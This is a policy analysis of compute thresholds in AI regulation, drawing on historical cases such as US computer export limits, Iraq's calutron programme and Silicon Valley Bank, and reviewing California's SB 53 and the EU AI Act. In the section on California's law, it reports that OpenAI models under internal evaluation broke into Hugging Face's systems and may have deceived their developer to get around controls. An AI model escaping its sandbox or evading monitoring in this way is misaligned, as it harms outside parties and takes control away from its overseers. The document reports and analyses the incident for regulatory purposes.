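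Leading AI developers have shown little of this reluctance so far. OpenAI, for example, soon followed o1 with o3-mini, which could replace it for mathematics and coding. If a leading developer did hold back an efficient method to protect its existing products, officials could learn about it only with access to the company's unreleased work.

### How often technology jumps

All these studies start with an industry that went through an important change. The research group AI Impacts instead examined how often progress jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs.

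They measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a metric had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump was 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to mean much.

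They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, and 18 of the 38 trends had none. Only ten events caused a large jump in a clear trend. Grace (2020) discusses the likely causes in *Discontinuous progress in history*:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
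| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Two transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 and 1,335 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes could finally fly far enough |
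| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | Perhaps a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and huge investment |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets could finally fly far enough |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

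The transatlantic flight and the missile came from steady progress that did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until it passed a threshold. Planes got faster for years before one could cross the ocean, and the first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted the 1957 jump. A dangerous AI ability could appear in a similar way. If building a weapon takes several skills and models lack only one, progress in the others will seem harmless until a model acquires the missing one.

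Jumps were also more common in features that were not the main purpose of a product. Germany built the Paris Gun to shell Paris, and its altitude record was a by-product. Expert knowledge of weapons is likewise a by-product of training a general-purpose model, so it might be more prone to jumps than the scores developers are trying to raise, though this is speculative.

Many famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin didn't noticeably change the trend in American deaths from syphilis, and Grace found the data on the printing press too uncertain to show one. The Toronto group's 2012 ImageNet winner was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

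The trends AI Impacts (2019) studied had, on average, one large, clear jump per 1,000 years. But AI Impacts acknowledged in a note on its methods that it had looked for jumps and that its sample was probably "heavily skewed" towards them, so the true rate is likely to be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8%, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied.

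We can't infer much about compute thresholds from these low rates, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of earlier progress and AI progresses very quickly. At Ho's rate, a sudden hundredfold fall in the compute a capability needs would be only two years of progress. AI Impacts wouldn't count that, and a ten-year jump would require a ten-billionfold fall. But a hundredfold fall is enough to take a capability from 10^27 FLOP to 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold.

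Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. She hadn't checked this pattern closely, but it suggests that a regulator who lowered a threshold after one jump might soon have to lower it again.

### Famous failures and forgotten survivors

The studies of leading companies also rely on selected cases. Henderson and Clark chose their industry partly because new designs had repeatedly disrupted its leading companies. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (2004) points out that researchers have rarely applied theories of failure to established companies that succeeded.

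Describing failures more often than successes can make the risk look much higher than it is. Suppose that 100 leading companies face a major change and 80 of them keep their position. If business writers describe 15 of the 20 failures but only five of the 80 successes, their readers will see a failure rate of 75%, when the real rate is 20%. Many people have heard that digital cameras ruined Kodak, but fewer cite Disney as a company that survived a technological change. Disney responded to computer animation by working with Pixar and then buying it.

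People also forget predicted changes that never came, or came much later than expected. By the 1980s, engineers had built lithography machines that used X-rays or beams of electrons instead of visible light. Chipmakers kept using the older technology, and Henderson (1994) described its "unexpectedly long old age" in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*. Anyone who prepared for a switch to X-rays or electron beams would have prepared for the wrong change, since the leading firms were losing to competitors that rearranged familiar parts.

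### Winning a market and escaping notice

A regulator has little reason to care whether a newcomer overtakes the leader, as long as the rules cover the newcomer's model. If an unknown company trained the world's best model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and reported it, the leaders would have a commercial problem, but the compute threshold would have worked. A leader can also keep its customers while its new models fall below the threshold, as most of Anthropic's did in 2026.

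Canon and Nikon were entrants only in the sense that they were new to making aligners. They were already well-known camera companies. An official working from a list of aligner makers would have missed them, but would have found them by watching every company with expertise in precision optics. Similarly, an official who followed large purchases of AI chips could have noticed DeepSeek's parent company years before R1.

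The critics' finding that established companies often keep their position is less reassuring for a regulator. A newcomer has to make something customers prefer to win a market, but its model can be good enough to cause harm even if it is worse than the leaders' models and loses money. Most start-ups in a boom fail and their products disappear, but if a failed AI company has published its model's parameters, other people can go on using the model.

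Kasper's engineers had Canon's machine in front of them and believed it was a copy of their own, which suggests that officials also shouldn't rely on leading companies to recognize what a rival has done.

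## How regulators in other fields were caught out by the measure they relied on

Regulators can also make Kasper's mistake and keep checking one thing when something else has become more important. The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limit on exporting fast computers. Officials raised the limit seven times in eight years, and it still did not cover machines that buyers could assemble themselves.

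### The limit on exported computers

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, where they might be used to design nuclear weapons. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out how exporters calculated the speed of each processor, adjusted it for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results. As with training compute, the figure came from the design alone, without any test of what the machine could do.

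Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials kept raising the limit:

| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
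| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two figures are legal definitions of a supercomputer, and the others applied to sales to countries such as China and Russia. The limit doubled about once a year on average over the period. Even so, McLoughlin and Fergusson report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that by 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed of a 1992 "supercomputer".

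Raising the limit freed ordinary computers from the rule but did nothing about clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers working together on one problem. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A processor on general sale ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and exporters needed no licence to export one. About 20 of them would reach 70,000 MTOPS if their speeds simply added up. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was a poor measure even of a single machine, because it largely ignored how fast the machine could move data.

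In 1995 a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already warned that clusters and easy upgrades were weakening the export controls, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). In February 2000, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". In 2024, Governor Newsom also used the phrase "false sense of security" about compute thresholds.

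Clusters were not a perfect substitute, though. Scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that they did not match a purpose-built machine. GAO gave these limitations more weight in *Export Controls* (2002), when it objected to the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. It argued that foreign governments could now buy computers they had struggled to build. The administration had justified the increase by forecasting, based on what computer companies told it, that ten manufacturers would be selling servers of that speed by early 2002, but by May only one was making them.

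GAO's 2000 report listed 12 ideas for fixing the controls, and several resemble proposals for AI. One was to count processors, but engineers couldn't agree on how to define one. Another was to control any machine on a public list of the world's 500 fastest, much as Becker's bill would cover the five fastest-moving AI labs. Commerce's advisers had studied three of the ideas, but none of those three dealt with clusters.

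Officials took more than ten years after the Stanford warning to replace MTOPS. Congress had made this harder by writing the measure into a 1997 law, and in 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing it would take a change in statute. The new measure finally took effect in April 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains how it worked:

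adjusted speed = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which made it especially useful for some military work. The formula counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave vector processors more weight. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at an actual speed of about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a cluster of ordinary processors did not reach it until 2.5 trillion.

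This was an improvement, since officials had adjusted the measure for the machine's design instead of just changing the number. But the weights were rough averages, and officials set the limit to allow for what Chinese clusters could already do. In GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006), auditors could not work out why the government had picked 0.75 over other figures. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would need no licence under the new limit.

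Nobody knows how much harm followed. In 1998, GAO found no evidence that foreign buyers had secretly upgraded American machines past the limit. But American officials had trouble checking how buyers used exported computers, and by early 2002 more than 700 checks in China were outstanding. The best-known breach, the illegal shipment of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, resulted from a failure of enforcement, not from how officials measured speed.

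US officials corrected a similar problem much faster in 2023. A year earlier, they had restricted exports of AI chips based partly on how quickly the chips could exchange data with each other. Nvidia and other companies then legally designed chips for China that stayed below the limits but that officials thought could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 2023 rules dropped the data exchange criterion and added one for performance density. The episode supports the critics' claim that companies design around a threshold, at least when they can sell a product that falls just below it.

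### Iraq's forgotten way of enriching uranium

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracked the nuclear material that Iraq declared under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992) writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the facilities they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site. Intelligence agencies were looking for a secret programme, but most experts expected it to use centrifuges.

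Iraq had put most of its effort into a different method, which used machines called calutrons. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and raising that share is called enrichment. A calutron enriches uranium by firing it, electrically charged, through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so it lands in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned them as slow and inefficient.

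By the 1980s computers and fibre-optic controls could make the separators much more reliable, and Iraq did not need the separators to be economical. Davis and Kay, who were inspectors, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that no export rule covered the materials, machine tools or electronics. Iraq ordered the huge iron magnet parts from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. The main plant, at Tarmiya, was designed for 70 large separators that would produce 15 to 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

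The Los Angeles Times (1991) called Iraq's method of enriching uranium the one most completely described in the scientific literature. The physicist André Gsponer says in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen this method, but his account came long after inspectors had confirmed it. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection, but it had never demanded one anywhere, and no government had asked it to do so in Iraq. Inspectors learned about the program because Iraq lost a war and had to admit them, and because a defector talked. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites, but each country decides whether to sign it.

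Iraq never built a bomb, but Davis and Kay estimated that it had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Only eight separators were working at Tarmiya when the bombing began. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq told inspectors that its calutrons had produced a total of about 1.3 kg of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 3% at one site and 7.2% at the other, compared with over 90% for weapons-grade material.

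The experts mistakenly ruled out a method because they thought a sensible government would have chosen a better one. For AI, a compute threshold offers some protection against the same mistake, since a developer who trains inefficiently uses more compute and is more likely to exceed the threshold. But officials still have to find out about the training run. Iraq's programme cost an estimated $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 27,000 people, yet the outside world did not recognize what it was. The chips and electricity needed for a large training run may therefore be harder to detect than defenders of compute thresholds hope, at least when a government wants to hide them.

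### Lending outside regulated banks

Before 2008, bank regulators relied heavily on a bank's capital, the money its owners stand to lose, as a share of the bank's own assets, adjusted for risk. A 1988 international agreement required banks to hold at least $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans.

A bank could avoid this by setting up a separate company to hold the loans. The company borrowed from investors for a few weeks or months at a time, and the bank promised to lend it money if the investors stopped lending. As long as the promise lasted less than a year, the bank needed no capital for it. American regulators closed part of the gap in 2004, but the new requirement came to only 80 cents per $100. The loans could be the same ones the bank would have held itself, and it might still have to pay for them in a crisis.

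Investment banks, hedge funds and other firms were also doing more of what banks did, under lighter rules. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in a June 2008 speech that the main kinds of lending and investment outside ordinary banks came to about $10.5 trillion in early 2007, with some double counting. He put the assets of the entire American banking system at the time at about $10 trillion.

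Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a meeting of central bankers in 2005 that new kinds of finance had made a severe crisis more likely, but several listeners dismissed the idea. In August 2007, investors began refusing to lend to the separate companies, and the market that funded them shrank by about a third by the end of the year. Congress's main response, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, let a new council place large financial firms under Federal Reserve supervision even if they weren't banks.

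By then the harm was enormous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that American households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth. Lending outside the banks caused only part of this loss, because many fully regulated banks had also made terrible loans.

Inference compute raises a similar problem, because a developer can get more capability from computing that the law doesn't count. But AI developers turned to inference because it made their models better, whereas banks moved loans into separate companies largely because the rules made it profitable.

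### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion line

Dodd-Frank applied stricter rules to banks with more than $50 billion in assets, on the theory that the failure of a large bank does the most damage. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed gave most of those banks much lighter requirements. Lael Brainard, a Fed governor, voted against the change.

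Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March.

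The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure put much of the blame on the bank's managers, but it also criticized the Fed. The rules in force before 2019 would have required the bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, so supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on. The Fed also averaged a bank's size over four quarters and then allowed it time to adjust, so Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024.

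Supervisors knew the bank had problems. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, about three times as many as similar banks. The review found that they had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems, partly because the Fed had encouraged a less assertive approach. Stricter rules might not have been enough either. The largest losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds that the bank planned to keep until they matured, and even the earlier capital rules did not count such losses.

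The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation initially estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion. Regulators proposed tougher capital rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets in July 2023 but had not adopted them by the end of 2024.

Like the state AI laws' revenue test, the Fed's measure of size was based on past figures, so it worked worst for a company that was growing fast. The Fed also failed to use its discretion, and the European Commission could make the same mistake. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold helps only if officials are willing to use it before a disaster.

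### Why the nuclear quantities have lasted

Since the 1970s, the IAEA has used nearly the same figures for a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for some waste. The figures are 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their work so that they would notice if that much went missing.

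Physics limits how far these figures can fall. A chain reaction sustains itself only if enough material is packed closely together, and the minimum, called the critical mass, depends on density:

critical mass ∝ 1 / density²

A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium needs a mass of about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction. Squeezing it to twice its normal density with explosives would reduce that to about 12.5 kg, and a surrounding layer that reflects neutrons back into the sphere would reduce it further. Going lower still is hard because explosives can compress metal only so much.

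Some critics think the IAEA's figures are too high. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that a skilled state could make a small bomb with about 1 kg of plutonium. If they were right, the official figure is eight times too high. At Ho's rate, a compute threshold that was exactly right today would be off by the same factor in 11 months. But the nuclear error stays about the same size from decade to decade, so inspectors can allow for it.

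Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, nearly 40 times the 10 tonnes that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. The measure was sound, but nobody had been able to apply it to the unreported uranium. North Korea is a more discouraging example because the inspectors there did their job. In 1992 they found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but it still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

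### What AI has in common with these cases

No known law of physics keeps the compute needed for a dangerous capability near today's thresholds. In this respect, AI thresholds are much more like the computer export limits than the nuclear quantities, and AI is changing faster than computers did. The export limit for civilian buyers took seven or eight months to double even when it was rising fastest, from July 1999 to January 2002. To keep up with Ho's estimate, a compute threshold would have to halve every three and a half months.

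| Case | Main reason the measure fell short | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Buyers combined machines that were each below the limit | Partly: training totals include clusters, but not everything behind a distilled model |
| Iraq | Inspectors counted only what Iraq declared | Yes, if a developer hides a training run |
| Lending before 2008 | Lending moved to places where it needed little capital | Yes, for inference compute |
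| Silicon Valley Bank | Size was a poor guide to how easily the bank could fail | Yes, for revenue and, less clearly, for compute |
| Nuclear quantities | The measure has held up | No |

Only Iraq was a complete surprise, because officials had not identified a dangerous programme that was already under way. In the other three failures, either someone in government or an official institution had pointed out the weakness years earlier, or supervisors already had the bank's problems on file. AI regulators may therefore be caught out even if the leading developers give them early warning. The warnings about compute thresholds from Hooker, Ball and others could likewise be correct and widely known for a long time before anyone acts on them.

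The computer limits suggest that changing a threshold is much easier than replacing the measure behind it. Lowering the AI threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would be the easier kind of change. Switching to a rule that took account of inference or test results would be more like replacing MTOPS, which took a decade.

A mistake about AI could also be harder to undo, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it. The Defense Department told GAO that high-performance computers lasted only three to six years, so any advantage from an export would fade. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government could repay its depositors.

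We can't infer from these cases how often such measures fail. Four of the five are included because something went wrong, and people write long official reviews of failures much more often than of thresholds that work. The fifth went well, but it depended on unusually favourable physics. The cases also don't establish how long a correction normally takes, or whether a different measure would have prevented the harm. To find out, someone would have to take a list of numerical thresholds from a fixed date, such as every one in American federal rules in 1990, and trace what happened to each.

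## Whether the rules can be corrected in time

California, New York and Illinois have written a threshold of 10^26 operations into their statutes, much as Congress did with the measure in the computer export rules. The EU made its threshold easier to change. In 2026 California had to try to correct its law after an incident that the law did not cover.

### Who can move the threshold

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a regulation that the EU's legislators allow it to adopt on a specific subject. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to do this when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The new figure becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months.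 Either can extend that period by another three months.

The Commission has not used this power so far. The threshold is still 10^25, although in 2025 Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26.

The Commission can also leave the threshold alone and designate a single model below it. The AI Act lists what to consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and how widely people use it. One sign of wide use is access by at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. There is no well-known case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. It would first have to notice the model, and if it waited until 10,000 businesses were using it, it would be acting rather late.

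Nobody in California has a comparable power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, but the threshold stays at 10^26 unless legislators change it by passing another law. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. A state web page that tracks such reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates up to 2039 but shows no filings yet.

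The law firm BCLP's *From Veto to Victory* describes the annual review as built-in flexibility. It quotes the governor's 2025 expert report, which said thresholds should be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". A yearly recommendation provides only a weak form of that flexibility. The Department of Technology must also follow any definition in federal law, as far as it fits SB 53's purposes, so a threshold set by Congress would probably influence California's.

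An earlier draft of SB 53 came closer to what the experts wanted. In July 2025, it let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation so that the law would keep up with technology (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September, legislators had replaced that power with the annual review. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the changes they made to answer the bill's opponents.

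SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. LawAI's complaint that the bill had almost no way to update its definitions is still partly valid, because the bill's cost thresholds would have changed only with inflation. To be covered, a model had to cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune from a model the bill already covered. A model efficient enough to cost less would have been exempt whatever compute threshold the agency set.

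Changing a California law is usually slow because a bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Legislatures can move faster when the main parties already agree. New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, though the amendment narrowed the law.

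### More models above the threshold, and less compute needed

Even an official with full power to change the threshold would have good reasons to move it in both directions.

The main reason to raise it is the growing number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Central forecast | 90% interval |
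|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They also expect the number of models added to rise each year. A regulator with a small staff could not look closely at 165 models, and many of those would be far behind the best by then.

These forecasts assume that developers will keep greatly increasing the compute they use for their models. If other companies are like Anthropic, which kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26, the forecast counts of models could be too high. A regulator would then have less work, but the rule would miss models just as capable as the ones it was expected to cover.

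The reason to lower the threshold is that a dangerous capability will need less compute each year, perhaps only a tenth as much at Ho's rate.

On the central forecasts, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would roughly double the number of models it covers by the end of 2028. It would also give officials about one more year before a model with a given capability could be trained with less compute than the threshold. Covering twice as many models adds a fairly small burden if crossing the threshold at first only requires developers to notify officials and run some tests, but a much larger one if every model above it needs a licence.

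Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers any model within a factor of ten of it. That would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is close to what Erben and colleagues recommend for the EU. The workload stays manageable because the threshold rises whenever the largest training run grows, but the compute needed for a dangerous capability is falling.

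Officials can use the number of models a threshold covers to estimate how much work it creates, and efficiency to estimate how much danger it misses. They could reasonably disagree about where to set a single threshold. They would do better with two: a low one for notification and basic tests, and a higher one for audits and other expensive duties.

### The incident that California's law did not cover

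In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. SB 53, which took effect in January, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

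The word "threshold" is confusing here, because SB 53 has two separate tests. The incident must involve a model above the compute threshold. It must also fit one of four descriptions of a critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
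- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI went through these one by one. The first three didn't apply because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. The fourth was arguable at best, since the models may have deceived OpenAI or may just have used every means available to finish a task. The last part is the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with so little damage is a long way from one that kills 50 people or costs a billion dollars.

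Accounts differ on whether SB 53 excludes the incident because it happened during an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. The law excludes only evaluations designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability.

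On either reading, the definition of an incident was too narrow, and legislators had narrowed it on purpose. According to the September 2025 committee analysis, they limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The same round of changes removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power, which would have been a quick way to adjust the law.

The annual review would not have helped either, because it covers only the three definitions that decide which models and companies are subject to the law. After the incident, a spokesperson for Newsom said SB 53 could be updated "based on evolving threats and needs". The legislature can amend any statute, but the annual review would not prompt it to change the definition that failed, "critical safety incident".

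#### Was the compute threshold to blame?

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gives a different explanation. He says California's November review of its AI rules traced the gap to the state's reliance on the compute threshold. If so, the Hugging Face incident would be the first real case of a compute threshold leaving officials uninformed about something dangerous.

He could be right about the models. OpenAI identified one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol and described another as more capable and unreleased, but their compute totals are not public. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, was below the American threshold. If all the models in the incident were also below it, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident even if people had died, because SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller models.

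Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Her remark might support him, but Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant compute, she overlooked at least Grok 3, which had crossed 10^26 seven months before the bill passed.

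But the state's public explanation concerned the incident rather than the models. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Arnold and Llerena also treat the models as frontier models and still find that the law arguably did not apply.

If California had used a threshold of 10^25, the incident would still have failed the second test. If it had kept a wider definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report this one, provided that one of the models was above 10^26. The narrow definition was enough to exclude the incident, whether or not the compute threshold also did. The case is therefore weaker evidence against compute thresholds than McCandlish suggests, but it is good evidence that a law can cover the right company and still leave officials uninformed.

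New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in exactly the same way. Their laws take effect on 1 January 2027 with a gap that has been known for months, and each state will have to close it separately. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also failed to cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and an earlier one at OpenAI.

The gap matters because SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma this evidence was meant to ease. Legislators may lock in a bad policy if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. In this case, Hugging Face and OpenAI published the evidence voluntarily. Even a mandatory report would have provided little evidence, since the state's form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

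Arnold and Llerena want companies to report an event before anyone is hurt if it is surprising, shows advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveals a security failure. They would give an agency limited power to refine this list by regulation, because nobody can say in advance which events will be informative.

### What California's review recommends

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that set up an expert panel. The order asked the panel to consider a way to shut down AI systems but did not require one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Two months later the state published the resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the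 Government Operations Agency wrote in consultation with the four panel members and the Office of Emergency Services.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's official announcement, describes three main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. Companies would have to report more incidents and prove they could shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

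According to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost, developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that auditors don't depend on the companies for work. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

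Several of these proposals would undo concessions that legislators made to opponents in September 2025. Legislators dropped mandatory audits, which were to start in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and limited some incident reports to cases of actual harm. Fourteen months later, the state is reconsidering all three decisions.

None of the recommendations in either account would change the 10^26 figure or let an agency change it. This is surprising given McCandlish's description of the review, since a report that blamed the compute threshold would normally propose an alternative. One possible explanation is that the new standards would not depend on the threshold. The governor's announcement says they would apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would include a two-person start-up, but legislators are unlikely to make such a small company pay for independent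 testing at every stage. They will need some way to decide which companies the bill covers, and training compute will again be an obvious candidate.

The state has used the courts as well as new rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the cyberattack in the same week as the review. A lawsuit can punish a company and bring out facts, but only after the harm has happened and somebody knows which company to sue.

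### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has been asking for stronger federal rules for some time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that in June 2026 the company called for the government to have power to block risky models. Anthropic wants federal law to cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

The best argument for lowering the threshold is that 10^26 operations misses most of the company's own models from 2026. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have kept quiet about that. A lower threshold of 10^25 would also match the EU's, so developers that sell in both markets would have only one threshold to track.

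David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, objects to the draft bill's compute threshold, but in the October post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces, he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". On 30 November he pointed out that the threshold, 10^25, is about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models, and argued that the rules would therefore reach small companies and independent developers whose models are far from the frontier. EconoTimes reports that he thinks rich companies could absorb the costs more easily, which would give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

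Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. An audit that costs $2 million is trivial for Anthropic but would take a tenth of a start-up's $20 million budget. He is also right to be suspicious when a leading company drafts rules for its competitors. (Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has an interest in the other direction.)

His comparison with 10^27 is less convincing. It measures the threshold against the largest training runs, but the relevant measure for safety is how much compute a dangerous capability needs. If a company can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 is at most a factor of ten below some frontier models, which is only a year's progress at Ho's rate.

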